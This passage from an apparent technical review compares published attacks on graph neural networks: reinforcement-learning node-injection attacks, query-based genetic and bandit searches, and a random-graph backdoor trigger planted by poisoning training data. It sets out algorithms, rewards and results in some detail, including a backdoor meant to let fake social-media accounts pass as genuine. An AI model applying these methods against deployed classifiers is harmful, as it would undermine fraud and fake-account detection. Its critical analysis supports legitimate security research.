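The owner hasn't trained the victim model yet, so the attacker can't query it. Instead, NIPA trains its own classifier on the poisoned graph and measures its error rate on a validation set of real nodes with known labels. The reward is +1 if the latest step increased the error rate and −1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues chose this over the change in accuracy because adding one edge often barely changes accuracy, and they found that such small differences made training unstable.

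The simplified reward can favour a less damaging attack. Suppose one sequence of three edges raises the error rate by one percentage point each time, and another raises it by 0, 0 and 6 points. Without discounting, the first sequence earns +3 and the second −1, although the second does twice the damage. An agent that maximises this reward learns to make steady progress and is penalised for edges that help only after later ones are added, although crediting such edges is much of the reason to use long-term reward.

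It is also unclear which labels the attacker used. The 2019 paper computes the reward on validation labels and the version published in 2020 computes it on training labels, yet the two report identical results. Either way, the attacker needs the graph, the features and the true labels of some real nodes. The simulated classifier and the victim were both GCNs, so the experiments don't test what happens when the attacker guesses the architecture wrong.

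#### What NIPA achieved

The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML after training on the poisoned graph. Accuracy on the clean graph was 85.38%. The fake nodes had about as many edges each as the real ones.

| Attack | 1% fake nodes | 5% fake nodes | 10% fake nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges and labels | 84.01% | 82.03% | 75.64% |
| Adapted gradient attack, random labels | 82.05% | 79.45% | 76.23% |
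| NIPA with random labels | 80.42% | 76.31% | 72.06% |
| NIPA | 79.02% | 74.61% | 69.81% |

For the random attack, Sun and colleagues connected the fake nodes in an Erdős–Rényi graph about as dense as the clean graph, then linked them to real nodes at random. With 10% fake nodes, this alone lowered the victim model's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points. Letting NIPA choose the edges lowered it by another 3.6 points, and letting it choose the labels lowered it by another 2.3. The 2.3-point drop is smaller than the spread between runs, but learned labels lowered accuracy more than random ones in all twelve settings across three networks, so the benefit is probably real.

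Learning helped the attack most when there were few fake nodes. With 1% added (28 nodes), NIPA lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and random injection by 1.4. Results were similar on the other two networks. With 10% fake nodes, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 62.0% on Citeseer and from 85.6% to 69.0% on PubMed. NIPA also did more damage when the fake nodes had more edges, or when the original graph had fewer, since a fake node can more easily influence a real node that has few neighbours. The poisoned graphs stayed close to the originals on several overall statistics, at least when there were few fake nodes.

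The set-up probably explains the strength of the random attack at 10%. Only a fifth of the real nodes had labels, and half of those went to validation, which left 281 for training. In the formal description of the attack, every fake node is added to the labelled set. If the experiments did the same, the 281 fake nodes supplied half of the training labels. An owner who trains on labels that users supply might allow this. A payment platform that assigns risk ratings itself probably wouldn't allow it, and NIPA would then lose control of the labels.

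NIPA gives every fake node the average features of the real nodes plus random noise with a variance of 1, instead of learning the features. In a network whose features record which words a paper contains, most averages are close to zero and the noise would swamp them, although Sun and colleagues describe the result as similar to real features. They left feature generation to future work, and the later attacks concentrate on it.

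### G2A2C: learning from the victim's scores

*Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) turns to evasion with G2A2C, an attack that tries to make the victim model misclassify one chosen node at a time. The attack needs the graph, the node features and queries that return the victim's scores, but no labels or surrogate model.

An attack on a target node $v$ runs as follows.

1. A feature generator reads the target's neighbourhood and produces features for a new node.
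2. An edge sampler links the new node to the graph, one edge at a time. After each edge, the attacker queries the victim about $v$.
3. The attack ends when the victim's label for $v$ changes. If the new node runs out of edges first, the generator makes another, until the node budget is gone.

The edge sampler gives every candidate partner a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one partner. A new node far from the target can't affect it, so the sampler adds 1 to the scores of the target's existing neighbours, which multiplies their odds of being drawn by about 2.7.

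The reward for an edge is the rise in the victim's loss on the target:

$$r_t = \mathcal{L}\big(v, G'_{t+1}, f(v,G)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(v, G'_t, f(v,G)\big).$$

Here $G'_t$ is the graph before the edge is added, $G'_{t+1}$ is the graph after, and $f(v,G)$ is the label that the victim originally gave the target. The attacker measures the loss against this label, so it doesn't need to know the true one. If the victim's probability for its original label drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the reward is $-\ln 0.6 + \ln 0.9$, or about 0.41. The attacker gets a bonus if the label flips. Creating a node brings no reward by itself, since a node without edges doesn't change any prediction. Unlike NIPA's reward, this one reflects how much each step achieved.

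#### Actor-critic training

Q-learning needs a value for every possible action, which is impractical when an action is a whole set of features. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022), which presents an earlier version of the attack called GA2C, gives the example of choosing 20 features out of 1,000, which can be done in more than $10^{41}$ ways.

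Both versions therefore use advantage actor-critic training, the "A2C" in their names. The actor, here the generator and the edge sampler, chooses actions by drawing from probabilities. The critic, here a third network called the value predictor, estimates how much reward is still to come. After a practice attack, the attacker computes the return actually obtained from each step onwards,

$$R_t = \sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j,$$

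with a discount $\gamma$ of 0.95, and compares it with the critic's estimate $V(G'_t)$. The difference $R_t - V(G'_t)$ is the advantage, and the loss for the actor is

$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\log p(a_t \mid G'_t)\,\big(R_t - V(G'_t)\big).$$

Lowering this loss makes an action more probable if its outcome was better than the critic's estimate and less probable if it was worse. The critic has its own loss, $|V(G'_t) - R_t|$, and lowering it moves the critic's estimates towards the returns.

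A critic helps the sampler move away from poor links even when their returns are positive. Suppose the sampler can link the new node to x, which returns 0.8, or to y, which returns 0.2, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Without a critic, trying y makes y more likely because its return is positive. One gradient step of size 1 on the two scores raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.55. With a critic that expects a return of 0.5, the advantage of y is −0.3, and the same step lowers its probability to 0.43. Trying x with this critic raises the probability of x to 0.57. Over many trials, the sampler would settle on x without a critic too, but it would waste queries because each attempt requires one.

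#### Sampling words with Gumbel-Softmax

Rounding erases small gradient steps for features, as it does for edges, so a generator that has to output plain zeros and ones would learn nothing from them. Gumbel-Softmax is a way round this. It replaces a random yes-or-no choice with a smooth function of the generator's output plus random noise. G2A2C uses the version for binary choices and sets feature $i$ of the new node to

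$$x_i = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\log z_i + g)/\tau}} + \frac{1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The generator's output for the feature is $z_i$, and $g$ is noise from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, and adding a half and rounding down turns it into either 0 or 1. With $z_i = 0.5$, noise of 1.0 gives a fraction of 0.58, so the feature is on, while noise of 0.2 gives 0.38, so it is off. Over many draws, a $z_i$ of 0.5 turns the feature on about 39% of the time, and a $z_i$ of 0.05 about 5% of the time. The temperature $\tau$ controls how steeply the fraction changes near one half, and therefore the size of the gradients, but it doesn't affect these odds.

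The attack uses the rounded features in the forward pass, so the victim model receives an ordinary node. In the backward pass it ignores the rounding and passes the gradient straight to the fractional values, a trick called the straight-through estimator. The edge sampler takes the new node's features as input, so the training signal for an edge can also reach the generator through them. Another loss penalises fake nodes with too many features. If the real features are continuous, the generator instead draws from a normal distribution, and the penalty grows as that distribution moves away from the real one.

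With three fake nodes per target, GA2C lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.5% to 57.1%. When Gumbel-Softmax was replaced with taking the highest-scoring features, accuracy fell only to 69.5%. Replacing the loss in the reward with accuracy, which gives no credit until a label flips, weakened the attack further, leaving accuracy at 71.3%. The attack would presumably be weakened in the same way if the attacker could see only predicted labels.

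#### Results against a GCN

In their main experiment, Ju and colleagues allowed one fake node with one edge per target. The table gives the share of nodes that a two-layer GCN misclassified. TDGIA uses the gradients of a surrogate model to design the fake node's features, and G-NIA trains a generator network to design them.

| Network | Features | No attack | TDGIA | G-NIA | G2A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
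| Cora | Discrete | 18.4% | 29.5% | 24.3% | 36.3% |
| Citeseer | Discrete | 21.1% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 49.4% |
| Amazon Computers | Discrete | 24.4% | 39.4% | 34.4% | 42.2% |
| Amazon Photo | Discrete | 17.8% | 32.5% | 25.2% | 33.6% |
| PubMed | Continuous | 21.9% | 67.2% | 68.3% | 74.1% |
| Wiki-CS | Continuous | 21.3% | 84.2% | 81.1% | 86.6% |
| OGB-Products | Continuous | 24.3% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 97.4% |
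| Reddit | Continuous | 8.5% | 91.8% | 94.6% | 98.7% |

G2A2C performed best in every comparison, but the type of feature affected the results more than the choice of attack. On the data with continuous features, every attack in the table made the GCN misclassify at least two thirds of the nodes by adding one new neighbour to each.

Ju and colleagues argue that G2A2C does better because a surrogate misleads the attacker when its architecture differs from the victim's. Their results give this little support. G2A2C was still ahead in the table, where the surrogate and the victim were both two-layer GCNs. When they switched the victim to a GAT but kept the surrogate, TDGIA's rate hardly changed on Cora, and it rose from 44.2% to 52.1% on Citeseer and from 67.2% to 81.2% on PubMed. G2A2C is the better attack in these tests, but perhaps more because it searches well than because it uses no surrogate.

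The GA2C experiments show that features and edges need to fit each other. The figures are again for three fake nodes per target on Cora, where accuracy was 81.5% without an attack.

| Features | Edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 80.2% |
| Learned | Random | 75.8% |
| Random | Learned | 76.3% |
| Learned | Learned | 57.1% |

Learned features alone lower the victim model's performance by 5.7 points and learned edges alone by 5.2, but together they lower it by 24.4. This result, from a test with several fake nodes and several edges each, is the best evidence in this section that choosing edges well is worth the effort.

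#### How many queries?

The G2A2C paper calls the attack query-based but doesn't report how many queries it makes. Training requires at least one query for every edge in every practice attack. It stopped only after 100 passes without improvement, and the test set had 1,000 nodes. If each pass covered the whole test set, training took more than 100,000 queries.

A tighter query limit seems to make G2A2C less effective. In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) limited G2A2C to the same number of queries per node as their own search. They found it weak at lowering accuracy over a whole test set, though it was not designed for that task.

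### Zhao and Zhang: one feature at a time

G2A2C generates all of a fake node's features at once, and it penalizes the agent for exceeding the limit on their number but doesn't prevent it. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, object that this produces fake nodes with far more features than real ones. Their attack, TEANI, first links the new node to the target, then adds features one at a time. At each step, the agent assigns a probability to every unused feature, samples one and queries the victim model. Its reward is the rise in loss, plus a bonus if the label flips. The attack stops when the label flips or the node reaches the feature budget, which is a hard limit.

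This turns one choice among $10^{41}$ into a series of choices among about a thousand, and gives the agent feedback on each word. It needs one query per feature, so a practice attack that adds 20 features takes 20 queries, while G2A2C, with one edge, might take one.

TEANI trains its agent by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of actor-critic training that limits how far the policy can move in one update. For each action, PPO computes the ratio between its new and old probabilities, and pushing the ratio beyond a set range, 0.9 to 1.1 in TEANI, does not improve the loss further. For example, if the agent chose a word with probability 0.20 and it worked better than expected, there is no benefit in raising that probability above 0.22 in that update. This helps with long sequences, where one lucky attack could otherwise distort the policy. Another loss term favours similarity between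 the target and its neighbourhood, to make the attack harder to detect.

With one fake node and one edge, TEANI raised a GCN's misclassification rate on Cora from 18.4% to 59.7%, while random injection raised it to only 19.5%. With at most ten features, TEANI still kept the rate above 40%, and in one attack that Zhao and Zhang illustrate, a single feature was enough. TEANI's advantage over G2A2C depended on the victim model. On Cora, it was 23.4 points against a GCN but only 3.1 against APPNP, a GNN that keeps mixing each node's initial prediction back in as messages spread. On Citeseer, the advantage against APPNP was only 0.5 points.

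The rates that Zhao and Zhang give for G2A2C, TDGIA and G-NIA on Cora and Citeseer match those in the G2A2C paper to the last digit, for all three victim architectures. They probably come from that paper, and so from attacks on victims trained differently from TEANI's. On Citeseer, Zhao and Zhang's GCN misclassified 28.7% of nodes before any attack, against 21.1% for the GCN of Ju and colleagues. TEANI raised its victim's rate by 35.5 points and G2A2C by 28.3, so about half of TEANI's 14.8-point lead in the final rate comes from its victim's higher starting rate.

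### TIRBA: aiming at the runner-up class

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* introduces TIRBA, the most recent of these attacks. TIRBA keeps G2A2C's actor-critic training and loss-difference reward but changes the information the networks have about the problem.

The change that matters most is class-centre guidance. The attacker looks up which class the victim considers second most likely for the target, on the reasoning that this boundary is the easiest to cross. It then averages the features of accessible nodes in that class to get a class centre $C$, and adds it to the generator's raw scores $z$:

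$$z_g = z + \alpha\, C.$$

If a word occurs in 30% of the runner-up class's papers, its score rises by $0.3\alpha$, and a word that never occurs there gets no increase. The agent therefore starts from a rough approximation of a paper in the wrong class and learns to improve it, rather than having to discover from queries which words go together.

TIRBA also changes the critic, which receives the target's representation $h_t$, the mean representation $h_n$ of the target's original neighbours, and the difference $h_t - h_n$. Linked nodes tend to be alike, so a large difference is a sign that the fake node has made the target less like its neighbours. Averaging over the target's whole neighbourhood can easily hide one odd node. Finally, the networks for features and edges exchange information halfway through, so each choice can depend on the other.

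The table gives misclassification rates for a GCN. PGD is a gradient attack.

| Network | No attack | Random | G2A2C | PGD | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.80% | 23.66% | 33.10% | 47.97% | 63.80% |
| Citeseer | 31.60% | 37.00% | 53.70% | 58.60% | 73.98% |
| Cora-ML | 21.50% | 22.83% | 35.21% | 52.38% | 58.93% |
| PubMed | 23.70% | 62.80% | 81.24% | 69.22% | 88.76% |

TIRBA outperformed every other attack in this comparison and also against three other architectures. On the first three networks, the second-best attack was PGD, a gradient method, which did better than the older reinforcement-learning attack.

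The experiment allows one fake node and one edge, and TIRBA always uses the first edge to connect the fake node to the target. The agent therefore has nothing to plan, as in RL-S2V's one-edit tests, and the table can't show whether it chooses edges well. The table does show that TIRBA picks features well. The ablation tests on Cora and Citeseer support this, since removing the class-centre guidance weakened the attack more than removing either of the other additions. TEANI also fixes the edge, but its agent still has to plan a sequence of features.

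TIRBA's features give it an advantage that the comparison doesn't show. G2A2C rounds its features to 0 or 1 on data like Cora, but TIRBA, as its equations describe it, leaves them as fractions, so a fake paper can have a value of 0.3 for a word. TIRBA's budget is supposed to cap the number of features above zero, but the formula that produces the fractions never gives exactly zero, and training penalises the sum of the features instead. A node with 1,000 features of 0.02 each would satisfy a budget of 20, although no real paper in Cora has features like these.

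In the PubMed row, one random node raised the GCN's error rate from 23.70% to 62.80%, 60% of the rise that TIRBA achieved. On Cora the corresponding share was 9%. In GA2C's experiments, by contrast, one random node per target left a GCN's accuracy on PubMed unchanged at 79.0%, and three lowered it only to 77.2%. The two groups must have generated or scaled their random features very differently. Until someone explains the gap, a high success rate on PubMed is weak evidence that an attack has learned anything.

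No published test shows whether TIRBA or TEANI is stronger. TIRBA's paper cites Zhao and Zhang but doesn't include their attack in its experiments, and the victim models differ too much for the two papers' figures to be comparable. For example, an unattacked APPNP misclassified 15.0% of nodes on Cora in one paper and 31.4% in the other. Against a GCN on Cora, the two attacks raised the error rate above its clean level by similar amounts, 41.3 points for TEANI and 44.0 for TIRBA. TEANI's increase was larger against a GAT (41.9 points to 30.1), and TIRBA's was larger against APPNP (37.3 to 24.5). TEANI's task was harder because it had to use whole words and was strictly limited in how many it could use.

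## Does reinforcement learning beat simpler search without gradients?

An attacker who can query the victim model can search for damaging changes to the graph without training an agent. They try some changes, keep the ones that raise the victim's loss most, vary those and try again. Most alternatives to reinforcement learning refine this kind of search.

Reinforcement learning has two possible advantages. An agent can plan, choosing an early edit for what it makes possible later. Once trained, it can also attack new targets without further queries, whereas a search must start over for each target. But training takes many queries and can be unstable, and the agent learns little if successes are rare.

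Reusing a trained agent saves queries only if there are enough targets. Suppose training takes 100,000 queries, roughly what G2A2C seems to need, and the trained agent then attacks without querying. A search that uses 1,000 queries per target needs fewer queries overall if there are fewer than 100 targets. At 50 queries per target, the threshold rises to 2,000 targets. The agent also has to do as well on new targets as on old ones, and RL-S2V did worse on new targets on Cora.

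### The genetic algorithm of 2018

The paper that introduced RL-S2V also contains a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates evolution. It works as follows.

1. The population is a set of 100 altered copies of the graph, all within the edit budget.
2. The attacker queries the victim on each copy. The copy's fitness is the victim's loss, so a fitter copy is closer to causing an error.
3. The fitter copies become parents. In crossover, a child keeps every edge that both parents have and a random selection of the edges that only one of them has.
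4. In mutation, each altered edge has some chance of moving one of its ends to a different node.

The cycle runs for 10 rounds, which makes about 1,000 queries per target.

On the artificial graphs, the genetic algorithm reduced the victim's accuracy more than RL-S2V did in all twelve settings, by between 0.6 and 7.0 percentage points. On the smallest graphs, with a victim that used two rounds of message passing, accuracy was 39.87% after the genetic algorithm and 42.93% after RL-S2V. Results were closer on real networks, where each attack could delete one edge. The two methods tied on Cora, the genetic algorithm was 0.5 points better on PubMed, and RL-S2V was 1.0 point better on Citeseer and 0.5 points better on Finance.

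However, the genetic algorithm had better information, because it used the victim's scores while RL-S2V received only labels. Dai and colleagues report no run in which RL-S2V also used scores. With labels alone, their genetic algorithm could not have ranked the unsuccessful copies, because they would all have had the same fitness.

### EvA: searching over lists of edges

EvA, the genetic search by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, attacks many nodes at once and tries to lower the victim's overall accuracy. It numbers every pair of nodes in the graph, about 3.9 million pairs on CoraML. A candidate attack is a list of these numbers, with as many entries as the budget allows. For each pair on the list, the attack deletes the edge if there is one and adds one if there isn't.

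Crossover cuts two lists at the same places and joins pieces from each. In the earlier example with edits a, b and c, only b and c together flip the label. The lists [b, a] and [a, c] both fail, but crossover can join b from the first to c from the second, and the resulting list [b, c] succeeds. The search doesn't have to learn that b is a good first edit, because it scores complete sets of edits.

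Mutation replaces some of the numbers at random, but each new pair must include an attacked node that the victim still classifies correctly. This avoids wasting edits on nodes the victim already misclassifies.

EvA's fitness is the victim's accuracy on the attacked nodes. The attacker can compute it from predicted labels, so EvA doesn't need scores, although it does need the nodes' true labels or a good guess at them. Accuracy is a usable guide only when many nodes are attacked. On a single node it is either 0 or 1, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues switch to a loss based on scores.

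The choice of fitness accounts for most of EvA's improvement over the older design. With a budget of 10% on CoraML, a plain genetic search that used cross-entropy as its fitness left a GCN at 76.86% accuracy. Improving only the mutation lowered this to 68.75%, while changing only the fitness, from cross-entropy to accuracy, lowered it to 48.32%. Both changes together lowered it to 41.99%.

#### The margin over PRBCD

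The main baseline in these tests is PRBCD, a gradient attack with full access to the victim model. It saves memory by computing gradients for only a random block of node pairs at a time. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on CoraML, which was 81.07% before any attack. The budget is a share of the edges attached to the attacked nodes.

| Attack | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
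| PRBCD | 76.44% | 73.17% | 66.48% | 58.51% | 52.67% | 47.19% |
| EvA | 74.80% | 68.97% | 52.95% | 41.99% | 37.65% | 35.37% |

The average gap in the table is 10.5 points, close to the roughly 11 that Akhondzadeh and colleagues report across their experiments. The gap varies a great deal, though. On Amazon Computers, a network of products that people buy together, it was 1.2 to 4.3 points. On a much larger citation network, with a budget of 1%, PRBCD did slightly better than basic EvA (66.27% against 66.86%). EvA reached 61.08% when it attacked the nodes in batches. Batches also helped PRBCD, but it still did worse than EvA with batches.

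In these tests, the victim model had not seen the attacked nodes during training. The gap almost disappeared when it had trained on the whole clean graph. With a budget of 15%, three attacks, including EvA and PRBCD, each left a GCN with 58.7% to 60.8% accuracy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues consider this setting misleading because a model could resist every attack just by memorising the clean graph.

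#### Memory and queries

EvA stores one number per edit for each candidate, so its memory use depends on the budget, not on the number of node pairs. It also became stronger when given more computation, through a larger population or more rounds, while PRBCD gained little from larger blocks or more steps.

With the standard settings of 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds, one attack queries the model on about 512,000 altered graphs. That is about 1,800 queries for each of the 281 test nodes in CoraML, not far above the 2018 algorithm. But the attacker must submit altered versions of the entire graph half a million times, which is realistic on a private copy of the model but hardly anywhere else.

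#### Objectives without a gradient

A genetic search can optimize any measurable goal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA against certificates, which are proofs that a node's predicted label can't change under, for example, up to three edge deletions. The defender obtains them by classifying many randomly altered copies of the graph and checking whether the winning label's share of the votes is above a threshold. Counting votes gives no useful gradient, but EvA can use the number of certified nodes as its fitness score. On CoraML, an attack with a 5% budget reduced the certified accuracy below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. The model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a test on labelled nodes would not reveal the attack.

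EvA also attacked conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels and guarantees that the true label is in the set with a chosen probability. The attack broke this guarantee and, with a different fitness function, made the sets larger and therefore less useful. This flexibility is an advantage only over gradient attacks, because a reinforcement-learning agent could also use any of these quantities as its reward. EvA's experiments did not include a reinforcement-learning agent.

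### Fewer queries, and the strength of random guessing

Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of queries by predicting their results. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* introduced GRABNEL, an attack that fits a simple statistical model to the queries made so far. The model estimates the victim's loss on a new altered graph and the uncertainty of that estimate. GRABNEL runs a genetic algorithm on this model, without querying the victim, and then queries the victim only on the most promising graphs. It changes one edge at a time and keeps the best result before changing the next, though it can later undo an edit.

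The table compares it with random search and the 2018 genetic algorithm. Each method is allowed 40 queries for each edit in the budget, up to 20,000 per graph. The figures are a GCN's accuracy.

| Data | No attack | Random | Genetic | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M (films) | 50.53% | 47.43% | 47.82% | 45.23% |
| PROTEINS | 71.73% | 19.46% | 14.88% | 10.82% |
| COLLAB (researchers) | 79.73% | 67.00% | 58.61% | 35.38% |

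Random search did almost as well as the genetic algorithm on two of the three. The large edit budget helps explain this. An average PROTEINS graph has 39 nodes and 73 edges, and the attacker could make about 46 edits, enough to turn it into a substantially different graph.

In the same paper's one-edit rerun of the RL-S2V experiment on small artificial graphs, GRABNEL lowered accuracy more than RL-S2V did. It made at most 100 queries per graph, while RL-S2V needed orders of magnitude more queries in total. Random guessing also did very well with up to 400 tries per graph. A 20-node graph has only 190 pairs of nodes, so an attacker could try them all, which left almost nothing for an agent to learn.

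Standard optimisation software can also produce effective attacks. *Derivative-free optimization adversarial attacks for graph convolutional networks* compared five optimisers from a public library, including random search, on one node, and all five found an effective attack. The resulting method succeeded on more than 95% of the attacked Cora nodes by changing at most eight edges. The paper doesn't compare its method directly with RL-S2V either, because that attack receives only labels.

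### A bandit attack and its guarantee

In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and learns only the payoff of the machine just played. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) treats each possible set of edge changes at a target node as a machine. The attack keeps a vector $v$ of fractional values, one for each node that the target could connect to or disconnect from. In each round it does the following.

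1. It draws a random direction $u$ and adds a tiny step $\delta u$ to $v$.
2. It changes the edges with the $B$ largest values, where $B$ is the edge budget, and queries the victim once.
3. It measures the loss $L$, which is the victim's probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class. A negative loss means that the attack has succeeded.
4. It moves $v$ by $-\eta\,\frac{N}{\delta}\,L\,u$, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $\eta$ sets the step size, then brings the values back within the permitted range.

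The attack comes with a mathematical guarantee about its regret, the total loss over $T$ queries compared with always using the best set of edges, $s^*$:

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(s^t)\Big] - T\,L(s^*) = O\big(\sqrt{N}\,T^{3/4}\big).$$

Dividing by $T$ gives an average regret of at most a constant times $\sqrt{N}/T^{1/4}$, which shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows. In the long run, the attacker's choices would on average be almost as good as the best one.

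This guarantee is of little use for a real attack. The proof assumes a convex loss, one with a single valley, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of a GNN often isn't convex. The guarantee also covers the average over all queries, while the attack returns only the last set of edges. And it only becomes informative after a very large number of queries. The loss lies between −1 and 1, so the average regret can never exceed 2. On Cora, with a constant of 1, the bound is about 20 after 50 queries and drops below 2 only after some 460,000. The proof is also puzzling because its limit on the error from rounding to whole edges does not shrink as queries accumulate. Over $T$ rounds, these errors could add up to a total proportional to $T$, which is more than the theorem allows.

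The experiments are more informative than the theorem. In them, the bandit attack and RL-S2V received the same loss as feedback and, by default, 50 queries. With up to five changed edges, the bandit attack succeeded on more than 80% of target nodes in three citation networks, while RL-S2V reached at most 80%. RL-S2V needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for similar success. It isn't clear whether these counts include the queries used to train the agent. If they do, RL-S2V had almost no training; otherwise, it used many more queries than were counted and still did worse.

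On Cora, the printed settings multiply the random direction by about 270,800 times the loss, while the values in $v$ can only range from 0 to 1. An update that large erases nearly everything from earlier rounds, so the next query tests a practically new random set of edges at the target. If the experiments used these settings, the attack that beat RL-S2V was close to random search. The random attack in the same comparison did worse, perhaps because it changed edges between arbitrary pairs of nodes.

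### QUGIA against G2A2C

For node injection, Liu and colleagues came closest to a comparison with equal resources when they tested G2A2C with a limited number of queries. Their own search method is called QUGIA.

QUGIA links each fake node to a target and some of the target's neighbours, and copies the target's features to the fake node. It then changes a fixed number of those features, setting high values to the minimum and low values to the maximum, and queries the victim for its scores. It keeps the new combination if the loss improves and otherwise returns to the previous one. It also keeps a running estimate of how useful each feature has been and picks the more useful ones more often. Over successive rounds, it tries fewer new features and concentrates on known ones.

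With fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph, QUGIA lowered accuracy on Cora to 81.5% and G2A2C lowered it to 95.3%. On PubMed, QUGIA lowered it to 82.0% and G2A2C to 97.4%. These figures are averages over a GCN, a GAT and an APPNP. They are so high that they must be percentages of the accuracy before the attack. QUGIA lowered accuracy more than G2A2C in all eighteen combinations of network and budget.

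Both attacks had the same number of queries, but the task suited QUGIA, which uses each fake node to attack several neighbouring nodes at once, while G2A2C uses each to attack a single target. When fake nodes are limited, this difference alone could produce a large gap in results, and Liu and colleagues attribute G2A2C's weakness to it. A fair test of the two ways of choosing features would give both attacks the same targets and edges.

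### Estimating the gradient from queries

Zeroth-order methods are a borderline case of non-gradient attack, because they never read the gradient but try to reconstruct it. *ZOO* (2017) showed that this works on image classifiers, with results comparable to a leading attack that had full access. *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which is about recovering private training data, gives a version for graphs:

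$$\hat{\nabla}\mathcal{L}(a) = \frac{d}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{\mathcal{L}(a+\mu u_j)-\mathcal{L}(a-\mu u_j)}{2\mu}\,u_j.$$

Here $a$ holds the $d$ edge values, each $u_j$ is a random direction, and $\mu$ is a small step. The attacker steps in each of $q$ directions and back, measures the difference in loss, and averages the results.

On graphs, even a perfect estimate of the gradient has the same faults as the real one. In the toy model, the real gradient wrongly predicted that adding one edge would flip the label. Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that an attack with estimated gradients can at best match PRBCD, which uses exact gradients. Many victim models would also reject fractional edges. ZOO also needs many queries. Wang and colleagues count two per node in every round, or 5,416 per round on Cora.

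These methods are also closer to reinforcement learning than they look. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) equates them in its title with training a policy that takes only one action. Both try random variations and shift towards the ones that worked well. The main difference for an agent that takes several actions is that it must also work out which of them led to the result.

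### Does planning help?

No single published comparison of these searches with a reinforcement-learning agent allows several edits, gives both methods the same feedback and clearly counts the agent's training queries. The existing results favour search when the attacker has scores and can query the target, but they don't show how much of that advantage is due to planning.

Planning may matter less than the case for reinforcement learning suggests, because in an evasion attack only the finished graph counts, and an attacker who works on a copy can undo any edit. The attacker then only has to find a good set of edges, and treating this as a sequence adds the difficulty of assigning credit to each step. Planning should be more useful when edits are visible and permanent, for example on a live platform that might suspend an account partway through the attack. None of the experiments here tests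 that situation.

Combinations of edits seem to matter at least sometimes. EvA's lead over PRBCD on CoraML grew from 1.6 points at the smallest budget to 16.5 at a budget of 10%, although its better fitness function may explain part of this. But in tests of GRABNEL's components, a greedy random search that chose one edge at a time had about the same final success as the full method on PROTEINS. A version that chose all the edges together ended up worse, presumably because it had too many combinations to explore.

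The better-supported argument for reinforcement learning is that a trained policy can be reused on new nodes. RL-S2V learned from labels alone, and on Cora it achieved over half of the possible damage on nodes it had never queried. The searches described here can attack such nodes only if the attacker runs them on a surrogate model.

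## How does a random graph work as a backdoor trigger?

Reinforcement-learning agents and genetic searches usually need many queries to find a weakness that the victim model already has. A backdoor attacker instead creates the weakness during training and needs no queries. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a random graph can serve as the trigger, and that the attacker can generate it without knowing anything about the model.

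The attack targets models that classify whole graphs. In one test case, each graph is the ego network of a Twitter user, which consists of the user, the accounts that follow the user or that the user follows, and the links among all of them. The model labels the user as fake or genuine, and the attacker wants fake users to pass as genuine.

### The attack step by step

1. The attacker draws a random graph with $t$ nodes, which will be the trigger.
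2. They pick a small share of the training graphs at random. In each one they choose $t$ nodes at random, match them randomly with the trigger's nodes, and replace the links among them with the trigger's links. Links between these nodes and the rest of the graph stay as they were.
3. They give every altered graph the target label, here "genuine".
4. The owner trains a model on the altered and unaltered graphs together.
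5. To use the backdoor, the attacker writes the trigger over $t$ random nodes of a new graph and submits it.

Steps 2 and 3 are feasible if, for example, the owner collects training graphs from the public and the attacker controls some of the contributors.

The attacker needs no gradients because the owner's training teaches the model to link the trigger to the label. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on all the training graphs, including the altered ones. The altered graphs have little in common except the trigger and the label, so the model can reduce its errors by learning that link. The attack works on any architecture that can detect the trigger. On the Twitter data, it succeeded on 82% of the fake users' graphs when the victim was a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that adds up the neighbours' representations instead of averaging them. It succeeded on 81%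 and 84% with two other architectures. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), a survey of such attacks, lists control of training samples as the only capability this one requires.

The attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture, but the architecture can affect how often the attack succeeds. *Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) tested random triggers of at most four nodes against three architectures. On AIDS, a set of small molecules, the success rate was 94.5% against a GIN, 49.4% against a GCN and 38.2% against SAGPool. SAGPool discards some nodes as it processes a graph, which may include part of the trigger.

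### Size, density, poisoning rate and generator

Four settings define an attack. The trigger size, $t$, is the number of nodes in the trigger. The trigger density, $\rho = 2e/(t(t-1))$, is the share of node pairs joined by an edge, where $e$ is the number of edges. The poisoning rate is the share of training graphs the attacker alters. The generation method is the random process that produces the trigger.

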